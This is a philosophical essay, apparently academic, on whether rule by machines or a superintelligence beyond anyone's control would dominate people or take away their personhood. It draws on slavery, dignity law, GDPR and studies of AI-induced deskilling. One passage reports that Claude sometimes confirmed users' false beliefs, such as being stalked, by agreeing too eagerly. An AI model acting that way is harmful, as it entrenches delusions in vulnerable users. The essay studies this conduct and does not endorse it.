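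Sparks and Jayaram accept that automation can pass on somebody's will. For example, a bank that decides on loans with an algorithm customers can't contest has only put the bankers' interests into code. They think automation makes people freer when elected representatives introduce it, citizens can challenge its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. *Digital Domination* treats the two positions as compatible, and they are, because both condemn the bank's use of such an algorithm.

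Good design alone doesn't meet these conditions. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) responds to a critic who fears that somebody with more power could use personal AI advisers to manipulate their users. Lang replies that advisers built to the plan he defends should rule out interference by third parties. On Pettit's account, that frees users from domination only if somebody else can make the company that runs the advisers follow the plan.

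Attributing the domination to the company gives the republican complaint a clear target and fits most machines now in use. But it makes the Difference premise irrelevant, because executives, bankers and officials reason as their customers do and would commit the same wrong if they used clerks instead of machines.

This argument also works only while somebody controls the system. If a company can retrain its system or switch it off, the company has power over everyone who depends on it, even if it can't predict each decision. If the system escaped the company's control, the company would still deserve blame for building it but would no longer dominate anyone through it. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would be such a system.

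### Rules with no will behind them

The other way to avoid the dilemma is to deny that domination needs a will. Gädeke thinks that a mugger dominates you only if laws or norms give him his power, but also that people can suffer domination beyond their relation to any particular dominator. In a sexist society, women in a park are worse off than men even if no mugger comes, because the law would take an attack on a woman less seriously. Vincent Chiao, a legal philosopher whom Sparks and Jayaram discuss, thinks the wrong of slavery is that the law declares the slave not to be the master's equal. On that view, a caste system dominates people through its rules, whoever applies them.

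Lovett and Pettit hold that a social structure dominates people only in a derived sense, by helping some individuals to dominate others. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is broader, and counts institutions among the things a dominated person may rightly resent.

Suppose a government's software unintentionally subjects benefit claims from certain neighborhoods to months of extra checks. On Gädeke's view, the software would dominate the residents if they already had a lower standing than others. But a human office with the same rules would dominate them just as much, because the complaint is about ranking some people below others, regardless of how the machine reasons.

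It is also unclear whether the complaint would apply to software that treated everybody alike, since no person would then rank below another. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that a system without a will can't be our social superior, any more than the dead legislators whose laws we still follow. A defender of the complaint could use Chiao's idea to reply that a law could still put people beneath a machine, for example by forbidding anyone ever to overrule it. Such a law would express something insulting about people, but people would have written it and could replace it.

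Sparks and Jayaram nevertheless think that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even with a perfectly just sentence. They say this is because you can blame or resent a judge, who may feel it, but can only complain about an automated process. They aren't sure how much this matters, because a society may not need as much emotional involvement as a marriage does. The explanation also applies only to machines without a will, since people could blame a machine that had one, though it might not care.

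## Whether control by a machine takes away personhood

On Pettit's account, a machine that nobody could stop would dominate people, and that alone would be a wrong. The Personhood premise goes further. It claims that people dominated by something whose reasoning differs in kind from theirs lose their personhood. Whether they could lose it depends on what the word means, and it has at least four senses:

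- *Moral status* is what makes it possible to wrong someone. A farmer can misuse a plough but can't wrong it.
- *Legal status* is a standing in law, with rights such as owning property and duties such as paying tax.
- *Practical capacity* is the ability to act for one's own reasons, which Korsgaard traces to our ability to step back from an impulse.
- *Recognition* is the treatment people get from others who regard them as persons, for example by asking their opinion and taking the answer seriously.

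Control could destroy any of these, violate it by disregarding a claim that the victim still has, wear it down gradually, or merely hide it from other people.

In the second step of the argument, people *lose* their personhood, so "taking away personhood" must mean destroying it. In the third step, the phrase must mean something that is always wrong. It is hard to find one meaning that fits both steps.

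### Personhood as something a community gives

Legal personhood is the easiest kind to destroy, because lawmakers create it. Until 1854, a French convict with a life sentence could suffer "civil death", which passed his estate to his heirs and dissolved his marriage while he was still alive. But ending legal personhood is not always wrong. A company is a legal person, and it can wind itself up without wronging anybody.

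Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat all personhood in roughly this way, as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community gives to something because doing so is useful. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, since the owner may be far away or impossible to identify. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly because the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor. Neither decision depended on anyone thinking the ship or the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest societies could create similar bundles for AI agents, such as a program that keeps earning money and paying for its servers after its owner dies.

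If personhood is only what a community grants, a human or machine ruler could take it away from some people by getting the community to stop granting it to them. But then a slave in a society where every free person approved of slavery would not be a person, and it would be hard to explain what was wrong with enslaving him.

Leibo and colleagues answer that calling something a person is a way of insisting that our obligations concerning it should come before other considerations. On this view, an abolitionist can insist that enslaved people are persons even in a society that denies it. But a slave-owner can insist just as firmly that they are not, and abolitionists thought he was mistaken regardless of which way of talking was more useful to his society.

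### Social death

The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared dozens of slaveholding societies in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). He defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means that slaves still form family ties, but society does not acknowledge their ties to parents, children or ancestors, so an owner may sell a child away from her mother. Patterson called this condition social death because free society sees a slave as existing only through the master.

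Social death is the best historical support for the Personhood premise. It shows that domination can almost completely destroy recognition of a person, at least by people who are not slaves themselves. It can also destroy most of a person's legal status, though even American slave law did not destroy all of it. James Madison wrote in 1788 that the law regarded slaves as persons in some respects and property in others. For example, courts tried slaves for arson even though slaves could not legally own houses.

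But Patterson's definition has to end with the word "persons", as it does, because slavery violates people's moral status without destroying it. If enslaving people destroyed their moral status, the raider who captured a free man would wrong him, but the owners who later bought and whipped him would not. A girl born into slavery would never have had any personhood to lose, so nobody would wrong her by enslaving her. Both conclusions are plainly false. Slavery does rob its victims of personhood in the sense of standing in society, but anyone who says it takes away their moral status denies the reason why slavery is wrong.

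Slavery's effect on practical capacity varies. Frederick Douglass, who escaped in 1838 and became a leading abolitionist, had learned to read in secret after his master stopped his lessons. When he was about sixteen, his owner sent him to a farmer known for breaking slaves. In his *Narrative* of 1845, Douglass wrote that the farmer succeeded and left him "broken in body, soul, and spirit". Some months later he fought the farmer off, and he described this as the moment he became a man again. Control wore down his ability to act for himself, perhaps nearly to nothing, but he recovered it.

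### The happy slave

Joshua Krook (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, comes close to the Personhood premise in *When Autonomy Breaks*. He argues that as AI becomes better than people at making decisions, it will seem illogical for people to keep making their own and get worse results. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court puts an adult who can't manage their affairs under a guardian's care. The AI would become guardian of the whole human race, and although it would act in people's interests, they would still become "something lesser, more akin to a slave".

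Krook holds that no reward can make up for this loss, and defends this with the example of the happy slave. The Virginia writer George Fitzhugh claimed in 1857 that the slaves of the South were the happiest people in the world, and Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina called them happy and content in a speech the following year. Krook replies that people in captivity can't truly be happy. He quotes Douglass, who wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy, and that their songs are no better evidence of contentment than those of a man cast away on a desert island.

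Douglass is a good witness against Fitzhugh and Hammond, who had strong reasons to believe what suited them. But Krook's general claim is too strong, because some people are probably happy in captivity, and a superintelligence might be very good at making them so. If the objection to its rule depended on people being secretly miserable, the objection would fail if they were actually happy.

A slave could be happy and still be a slave. Whether he has lost any personhood depends on how he came to be content. Krook borrows the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons are distinguished by having wishes about their own desires, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. One contented slave may have thought hard about his situation and decided to make the best of it, which takes as much practical capacity as rebelling. Another may have stopped asking what he wants because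 the answer never made any difference. That capacity has probably weakened in the second man, and his contentment would hide this from his owner and maybe from himself.

A conservatorship doesn't take away personhood either. It removes some legal powers, such as the power to sign contracts, but guardians have duties to the people in their care because those people are still persons. Krook points out that the law doesn't hold someone fully responsible for a crime committed without autonomy, for example while insane, but a court that excuses a defendant for this reason still treats him as a person.

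His claim that it would be illogical to choose for oneself is also doubtful. He assumes that the only point of choosing is to get a good result. That may be true of choosing a cancer treatment, but someone who marries the person a machine picked out has missed something, even if the marriage turns out well.

### The patient and the conscript

An unconscious patient on a ventilator is under more complete control than a slave, since a machine controls her breathing. We would not say that the ventilator dominates her, because it has no will. Her injury, not the ventilator, has left her unable to act for reasons. A nurse who took mocking photographs of her would still wrong her, so losing that ability, at least for a time, does not remove moral status.

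Some philosophers would disagree if she were never going to wake up. Peter Singer, for example, reserves the word "person" for beings that are aware of themselves. A defender of the Personhood premise could appeal to this view, since it implies that permanently destroying someone's mind destroys the person too. But a superintelligence could dominate everybody without damaging their minds.

A conscript gets orders about when to sleep, what to wear and where to risk his life, and he may go to prison if he refuses. He loses many ordinary liberties but typically keeps his legal status, and he certainly keeps his capacity to act for reasons. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, an order from a superior was not a complete defense, though judges could reduce the sentence because of it. This rule presupposes that soldiers keep the capacity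 to act for reasons, since a soldier can only be guilty of obeying a criminal order if he could still have seen a reason to disobey it.

| | Moral status | Legal status | Practical capacity | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | Violated | Mostly destroyed | Often survives, sometimes worn down | Destroyed in free society |
| Happy slave | Violated | Mostly destroyed | Survives or worn down, and hard to tell which | Destroyed in free society, though the owner may be fond of him |
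| Unconscious patient | Intact | Intact, though others decide for her | Missing because of her injury | Usually intact |
| Conscript | Intact if the draft is just | Restricted | Intact | Partly hidden by rank and uniform |

Control does not destroy moral status in any of these cases. The conscript is the hardest case for the Personhood premise, since many people think a democracy may sometimes draft soldiers, and none of them believes that drafting soldiers makes them less than persons.

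### Dignity that nobody can take away

The argument from human dignity faces the same difficulty. The papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) opposes letting AI dominate humanity. It also holds that a person's dignity does not depend on their capacities, which protects infants, people with severe dementia and the patient on the ventilator. If so, no loss of ability can take dignity away, and it seems to follow that a machine that made all our decisions, and left us unable to make any, would leave our dignity intact.

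German constitutional law avoids this problem. The constitution's first article declares human dignity inviolable, and lawyers have long interpreted it through the jurist Günter Dürig's heavily Kantian formula that the state must not turn a person into a mere object. The formula's best-known application concerns the Aviation Security Act, which Germany passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act allowed the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it as a weapon against people. According to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006), the federal president signed the act but urged the country's highest court to review it.

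The court declared the provision void on two grounds. Its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that the federal government had no power to make such a law. The second ground was that shooting down innocent passengers violates their right to life and their dignity. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the judges reasoned that the state would be treating the passengers as objects by using their deaths as a means of saving other people. It made no difference that the passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway.

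The same judgment distinguishes having dignity from having it respected. Every human being has dignity, whatever their abilities, health or social standing, and nobody can take it from them. But others can violate the claim to respect that comes with it. The encyclical's two positions are therefore consistent, because a machine that ruled people could not remove their dignity, but its rule could still be an affront to it.

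This suggests a way to repair the four-step argument. The second step would be that domination *treats* people as less than persons, which is close to what Weizenbaum meant by dehumanization, and the third would be that treating people this way is always wrong. The conclusion would then follow even if nobody lost anything permanently.

But the repaired argument no longer depends on how machines reason. Shooting down the plane would have violated the passengers' dignity because of what the state did with them, and the state's ministers and pilots reasoned like anybody else. The judges also found that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate the attackers' dignity, because it would treat them as responsible for their own choices. They still held that the constitution didn't let the armed forces use military weapons for this. So the German rule depends on whether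 someone takes account of a person as a person, and killing can pass this test while a milder act fails it. A superintelligence that consulted people, explained itself and left them alone might pass too. A defender of the repaired argument would have to show that merely *having* unchecked power over people treats them as objects, which is much less obvious than the claim that shooting them down does.

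### The right to a human decision

European Union law applies a similar idea to computers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If a bank's software refuses someone a mortgage and no person was involved, the applicant may have grounds for a complaint.

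The right has three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract, decisions authorized by national or EU law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is a contract or consent, the applicant can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The word "solely" could be a large loophole, because a clerk might approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

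*The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), by the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, traces how Europe came to have a right to human involvement in automated decisions and the United States did not. She argues that European lawmakers saw automated decisions as a threat to the dignity of the people they concerned, whereas American law tended to welcome automation as fairer and more objective than human judgment. The American view is reasonable too, since a human loan officer in Chicago in 1960 could understand a Black family's circumstances and still deny them a mortgage because of their race.

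The disagreement is partly about which sense of personhood matters. For the European lawmakers, an applicant has not received recognition if no human has considered them. An American defender of automation could reply that a prejudiced official gives less recognition than a machine that ignores race. But neither tradition supports the Personhood premise as it stands. Article 22 presupposes that the people it protects are still legal persons, since it gives them a right that they are expected to use. It also allows machines to decide as long as somebody is there to answer for the decision, which makes it a limited check on power of the kind republicans want.

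### Evidence that reliance on AI wears skills down

Practical capacity is the best candidate left for the Personhood premise, because someone could in principle destroy it, and destroying it would nearly always be wrong. Researchers have not measured the whole capacity, but they have tested whether people get worse at particular mental tasks after using AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had the answers, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the assistant solved fewer of these and skipped more than people who had never had it.

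The researchers noticed a flaw in the first version of the experiment, which left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people who couldn't do fractions from the unassisted group, but kept such people in the AI group if the AI had solved the problems for them. In a second version they tested everybody beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The loss was greatest among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, but they had chosen how to use it, so they may have differed in other ways.

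Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those allowed AI scored higher on both tests, and they also wrote better essays a week later, when nobody had any help. However, the few who had simply let ChatGPT write for them lost their advantage by the second session.

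*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and many other studies. In one, 52 software developers learned to use a new programming library, and those with AI did much worse on a quiz afterwards.

| Unaided test | People who never had AI | People who had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version (Liu and colleagues) | 74% | 57% |
| Fractions, second version (Liu and colleagues) | 77% | 71% |
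| Programming quiz (in Riva and colleagues) | 67% | 50% |
| New topic, same day (Contractor and Reyes) | 56% | 64% |
| New topic, a week later (Contractor and Reyes) | 50% | 54% |

The studies differ in what people had to gain. Liu and colleagues paid the same amount however many problems a person solved, so people had little reason to learn from the assistant. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. The design of the tutor also matters. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the loss.

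People may also fail to notice how a machine has affected them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI helped people play a disc game while it was available but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. People who did better with its help tended to do worse alone. Yet those who had used it rated their own success in the unaided round higher than those who hadn't.

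Less is known about people who already have a skill. In one study, doctors found adenomas (a type of growth) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. That drop could be serious because adenomas can turn into cancer. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Customer-support agents, by contrast, kept part of their gains when their AI assistant went down.

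### Evidence from real conversations

Somebody who forgets how to add fractions is no less of a person. Personhood depends on the ability to judge what is true and worth doing, and to act on that judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish losing a skill from losing power over one's life. In their example, a sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over his life. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

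The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated each remaining conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. They rated potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,100), was that Claude might distort a user's view of reality, usually by agreeing too eagerly. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude confirmed it. Others had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and tell them when to send it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem, compared with fewer than 1%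 of those about software.

A smaller number of cases showed signs of actual harm. About 0.048% of conversations contained evidence that someone had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% that someone had acted against their own values. After sending messages that Claude had drafted, some users wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of Claude replacing somebody's values, but they could have detected one only if the user had noticed and said so.

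The researchers tested the rating model against human raters and report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a weak check on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone changed over months. It also doesn't show how often the same people would have taken bad advice from a friend or a horoscope. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why, and the kinds of users who chose to give ratings may have changed.

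The study's most troubling result is that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The rate was lower than usual where they had acted against their values, apparently because many regretted it, but higher where they had come to believe something false. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" has stepped back and judged the message by their own standards, so their practical capacity is working. People who stayed satisfied had less chance of correcting themselves. They are a little like the happy slave, although nobody was forcing them to stay.

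That exception is important for the Personhood premise. None of the machines in these studies had unchecked power over anyone, and users could stop using them at any time. So the evidence is about relying on a machine, not being dominated by one. Douglass taught himself to read under almost total domination, while a free person who lets a chatbot write every difficult message may slowly get worse at writing them. A superintelligence with power over everybody might even protect people's abilities by refusing to do their thinking for them, as a good teacher does.

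Children may be at greater risk than adults. Riva and colleagues distinguish deskilling, the loss of an ability, from *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire it. If a machine made every choice for a person from early childhood, that person might never learn to weigh reasons, and would not know what was missing. Most research so far has followed people for only minutes to weeks, so it can neither confirm nor rule out this effect.

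## Whether a difference in reasoning could justify the prohibition

Even if the Difference premise is true and no machine will ever reason as people do, the ban on machine domination needs an argument, because a difference in reasoning isn't what makes domination wrong. The farmer who broke Frederick Douglass had a body, a childhood and the ability to step back from his impulses, just as Douglass did, and he still wronged him.

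A difference in reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make control wrong, either. A drought can limit a farmer's choices more than a landlord can, and weather doesn't reason at all, yet the drought doesn't wrong him. A defender can answer that the prohibition concerns only machines with a will. But a human with the same will and power would dominate the farmer too, so we still need to know what the machine's way of reasoning adds.

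A difference in reasoning might mean that no reform could make a machine's power over humans acceptable. People can often make another human's power over them legitimate, for example by electing that person, binding them with laws and keeping the ability to remove them. A bridge principle from the difference to the prohibition would have to explain why a machine's way of reasoning rules this out.

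### Sharing people's concerns

Perhaps it is wrong to rule people without sharing their concerns. This principle fits the versions of the Difference premise that come from Weizenbaum and Dreyfus, since a machine with no childhood and nothing to lose can't share many of those concerns.

Susienka makes a similar case about judges and doctors in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. When a court sends someone to prison for life, Susienka argues, a person who understands what this means for that particular life must make the decision and stand behind it. A machine can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and isn't vulnerable as people are. The objection would stand even if the machine always reached the same verdict as human experts.

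But it seems possible to make good decisions by taking account of people's concerns without sharing them. A judge with no children can decide well who should look after a child. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) discusses a yacht club whose board makes rules for the marina. The board may have interests of its own, such as keeping its paperwork simple, provided that its rules rest mainly on reasons the members already have. Sharing people's concerns also does not make a master safe. Slave-owners who loved their own children sold other people's. A ruler who wants the same land as his subjects has a motive to take it, which a machine may lack.

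Susienka could reply that the relationship matters as well as the quality of the decision. A doctor has a duty to her patient, and she fails in it if she merely passes on the software's output, however accurate. This is persuasive, but it is an objection to the doctor's conduct. Like Buchanan's summary of Weizenbaum, it gives doctors and judges a reason to keep making certain decisions themselves. It would not apply if a machine seized the hospital by force, because no doctor would have handed over a decision.

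### Reasons that people can contest

Another possible principle is that those who hold power over people must give reasons that people can understand and dispute. Rost distinguishes two ways a decision-maker can fail to do this. Its reasoning may be opaque, meaning people can't access it, or incomprehensible, meaning they couldn't follow it even with full access.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again, is a simple statistical model that is opaque only because its developer kept its workings a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its opacity and limits. A patient reader can follow a 200-page judgment because, in Rost's view, the judge and the reader have minds built in the same way. A superintelligence, however, might rely on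 steps of thought that no human can perform.

A difference in kind would do harm if it made a ruler's reasoning impossible to follow, because no human court could then properly hear an appeal. But unfamiliar reasoning isn't always hard to follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by an unfamiliar method that anyone can follow once it is explained. A chess engine, on the other hand, applies rules a child could learn but examines too many positions for anyone to follow the whole calculation. The need for appeal therefore rules out any power whose reasoning people can't follow, whether because the reasoning differs in kind or because there is too much of it.

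The obstacle may also be smaller than it looks, because checking a plan is often easier than coming up with one. Engineers might be able to test whether a machine's design for a flood barrier would hold, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Rost thinks a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans can follow. It would lose much less if humans only had to be able to check its results.

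It is also unclear which reasons people are entitled to. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which moved a decision-maker, from normative reasons, which count in favor of the decision. They argue that an explanation needs motivating reasons, which after-the-fact accounts of a model's decisions can't supply. A justification needs only normative reasons, so people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Human courts seem to work in much the same way. An appeal court examines the reasons a judge wrote down, which may not be the ones that moved the judge, since people often misreport what influenced them.

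*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives a reason to want more than a justification, which shows that a decision was permissible but not that the right person made it by the right procedure. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, similarly complain that writers on automated decisions have discussed fairness at length but paid little attention to why those in control are entitled to decide. If a landlord's software evicts a tenant who really has broken the lease, the tenant may still want to know who gave it that power. This is a fair question, but the tenant could ask it about a human bailiff too. In both cases the answer depends on laws and procedures, not on how the bailiff or the software reasons.

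### The standing to give orders

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall offers a principle about who can have authority. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. If he notices your pain, he has a reason to move, and anyone else who could relieve it has a reason to help. You could also demand that he get off. According to Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), the demand gives him a different sort of reason, which he can accept only if he accepts your authority to make the demand and to hold him responsible if he ignores it.

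A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups has an authority that the private lacks. But she also assumes that he would deserve blame for refusing without an excuse, and that he could see this for himself. She must therefore credit him with the authority to hold himself responsible, which they share. Otherwise her order would be only a threat. Darwall concludes that anyone who claims authority over people must be able to justify it to them in a way that respects them as equals.

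A defender of the prohibition can argue from this that only a being that can answer to others, and hold itself responsible, can have authority over persons. If no machine can do both, then whatever a machine tells people to do is either advice or a threat, and no law could turn it into the machine's own command. The machine's lack of authority would then be permanent, as the defender wants.

However, Darwall's requirement is an ability to take part in relations of mutual accountability, and it does not restrict that ability to humans. Whether a machine could have this ability depends partly on whether it could treat a complaint as a reason, which is Boghossian's question again. A machine might do mathematics in a way no human does and still be able to recognize that it had wronged someone and make amends.

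A machine might not need its own standing, either. A red light has no standing, but drivers must still obey the law behind it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and lawmaking, notes that legal authority always depends on a rule of a particular legal system that grants it. A legislature could presumably adopt such a rule for software. Darwall's principle would then require the legislature, not the software, to answer to citizens.

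A machine's lack of standing also does not by itself protect anyone from domination. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves open whether an AI system could have authority over a person, since authority may require moral responsibility, but adds that some people may act as if the system had authority anyway. A ruler who can force people to obey does not need authority. A human usurper can have every ability Darwall requires and still have no right to rule, so his subjects have much the same complaint as the subjects of a machine.

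### Whether a difference in kind fixes rank

Adler thought that differences in kind determine how beings may treat one another. In his 1967 Aspen lecture, he argued that people are persons, and everything else on earth is a thing, because people are superior in kind. If people were superior to animals only in degree, he argued, superior people would be as justified in enslaving inferior people as we are in harnessing oxen.

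He said that claims about inferior races may well be false, but he did not think this was a sufficient answer, because individuals do differ widely in ability. He imagined a future in which overpopulation threatens everyone and accurate tests divide humanity into an elite and the rest. The elite includes the people who control the most powerful machines, and it has a monopoly of force. If people differ from animals only in degree, he asked, what would be wrong in principle with killing the lower half?

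If persons rank above things, and a machine is a thing, then a machine that ruled people would reverse the proper order.

But equal rights need not depend on superiority. In an election, a citizen of 19 and one of 50 have one vote each, although one may know far more about politics. Both have reached voting age, and being older doesn't give anyone an extra vote. Similarly, everyone who can make demands of others and answer for their own conduct may have the same basic authority however clever they are, as Darwall holds. Adler's elite could prove beyond doubt that it was more intelligent without showing that it had any right to kill or enslave. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of other people.

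By Adler's definitions, passing a threshold creates a difference in kind, but only a superficial one, which he thought was not enough. Some philosophers he mentioned, including Wilfrid Sellars, held that a robot able to converse in ordinary language would be entitled to count as a person. Adler objected that persons also need free will, which he believed no wholly physical being could have. People who reject this claim about free will can still say what is wrong with slavery, for example that a slave has a life of his own to lead and can rightly object when someone else takes it over.

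The principle of rank could also justify machine domination, because the Difference premise does not settle which kind is superior. In 1985, Adler worried that a machine able to match or surpass human thought would leave people with no basis for their special rights. He did not discuss a machine with some power of thought that people lack. By his own reasoning about oxen, such a machine would be entitled to use us as we use oxen. The principle would then forbid domination by machines inferior to us but permit it by the machines that people have most reason to fear.

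A defender might say that there are only two ranks, persons and things, and that nothing outranks a person. This repairs the argument, but only by giving up the idea that superiority gives a right to rule. It also answers Adler's question about the elite, since clever people would not outrank other people. The remaining rule is that no person may have a master. It protects people from both human and machine masters, and would protect machines from us if they turned out to be persons.

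### Raz's case for obeying a better judge

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, developed the theory that best supports the other side. The problem of authority, for Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, is how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, called the service conception, has two main conditions:

1. You would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting the authority's directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
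2. On the matter in question, complying with those reasons is more important than deciding for yourself.

Placani notes that these conditions may not always be sufficient and that other moral considerations can matter. Raz also requires that people be able to know that the authority meets the conditions.

If an authority is legitimate, its directive replaces the reasons it was meant to weigh. If two neighbors ask an arbitrator where their fence should go, and each then merely adds the decision to his old arguments and weighs everything again, they have gained nothing by asking. Similarly, a yacht club member who learns that the board has banned inflatable slides from the marina need not reconsider the case for slides.

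Neither condition is about how the authority reasons. If a machine met both, it would be odd to disobey its good directives merely because the machine reached them in an unfamiliar way.

Darwall thinks such a test is too easy to pass. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) examines a case in which Darwall would provide better for his retirement by obeying a financial expert than by choosing for himself. Yet the expert has no right to his obedience, and he wouldn't wrong her by ignoring her. According to *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall's general objection is that the benefits of treating someone as an authority are the wrong kind of reason to think they are one.

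Raz agreed that the expert has no such authority. He argued that once she has named the best fund, Darwall knows as well as she does which one to choose, so he no longer does better by treating her word as an order. McBride notes that Raz's typical cases of real authority instead involve coordinating people, as when a legislator settles which side of the road to drive on, or drawing a line where reason leaves the boundary vague.

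This reply greatly weakens the case for rule by a superintelligence. If Raz is right, superior knowledge gives people a reason to believe the machine but no duty to obey it. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Coordination often depends less on how brilliant a rule is than on whether everybody follows it.

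### An autopilot, a diagnosis, a sentence and a government

An autopilot that follows the pilot's settings hardly raises the question of authority, but the collision-warning system in the same cockpit does. When two planes get too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed its system's instruction to descend. The other crew's system instructed them to climb, but they obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. The planes collided and 71 people died.

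The warning system passes Raz's test. Each crew does better by treating the instruction as final than by weighing it against other opinions, and no pilot has an important interest in working out the answer alone when only seconds remain. The system compares distances and speeds, which is nothing like human deliberation, but that difference gives pilots no reason to ignore it.

A diagnosis is a claim about what is true, so a machine that makes one would be what Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, calls a theoretical authority, one that gives reasons for belief and not for action. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether a reliable AI's output should replace a user's own evidence or be added to it. He prefers adding it, and thinks replacement is especially risky with AI systems because they are opaque and give few signs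 when they are failing.

Suppose a program that reads scans correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, and 1 in 100 patients of a certain age has the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, it will flag 9 of the 10 who are sick and 99 of the 990 who are healthy. A flagged patient has only about an 8% chance of being ill, and a doctor who relied on the program's result and ignored the patient's age would greatly overestimate that chance. But if the program had already allowed for age, a doctor who corrected for it again would count it twice. So whether a doctor should combine the result with what she knows or let it replace her own judgment depends on what evidence the program has used.

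A difference in reasoning is a reason for caution. A human doctor who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, and her colleagues recognize the signs. A program that fails in unfamiliar ways may give no such warning, so a good record with common diseases is weaker evidence that it will do well with rare ones. More testing can reduce this worry. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* accepts that medicine can tolerate opacity because trials can measure a machine's accuracy over time.

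A patient with incurable cancer may have to choose between more chemotherapy and going home. Even if a machine could predict which she would regret less, Raz's second condition might fail, because it may be more important that she decide for herself than that she avoid regret.

Raz's test is hard to apply to a defendant, since going to prison doesn't obviously help him do what he has reason to do. It applies more easily to the judge. A program would meet the first condition if following it made judges' sentences more just. COMPAS probably doesn't meet that condition. According to Rost, an investigation found large racial disparities in its predictions, and later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

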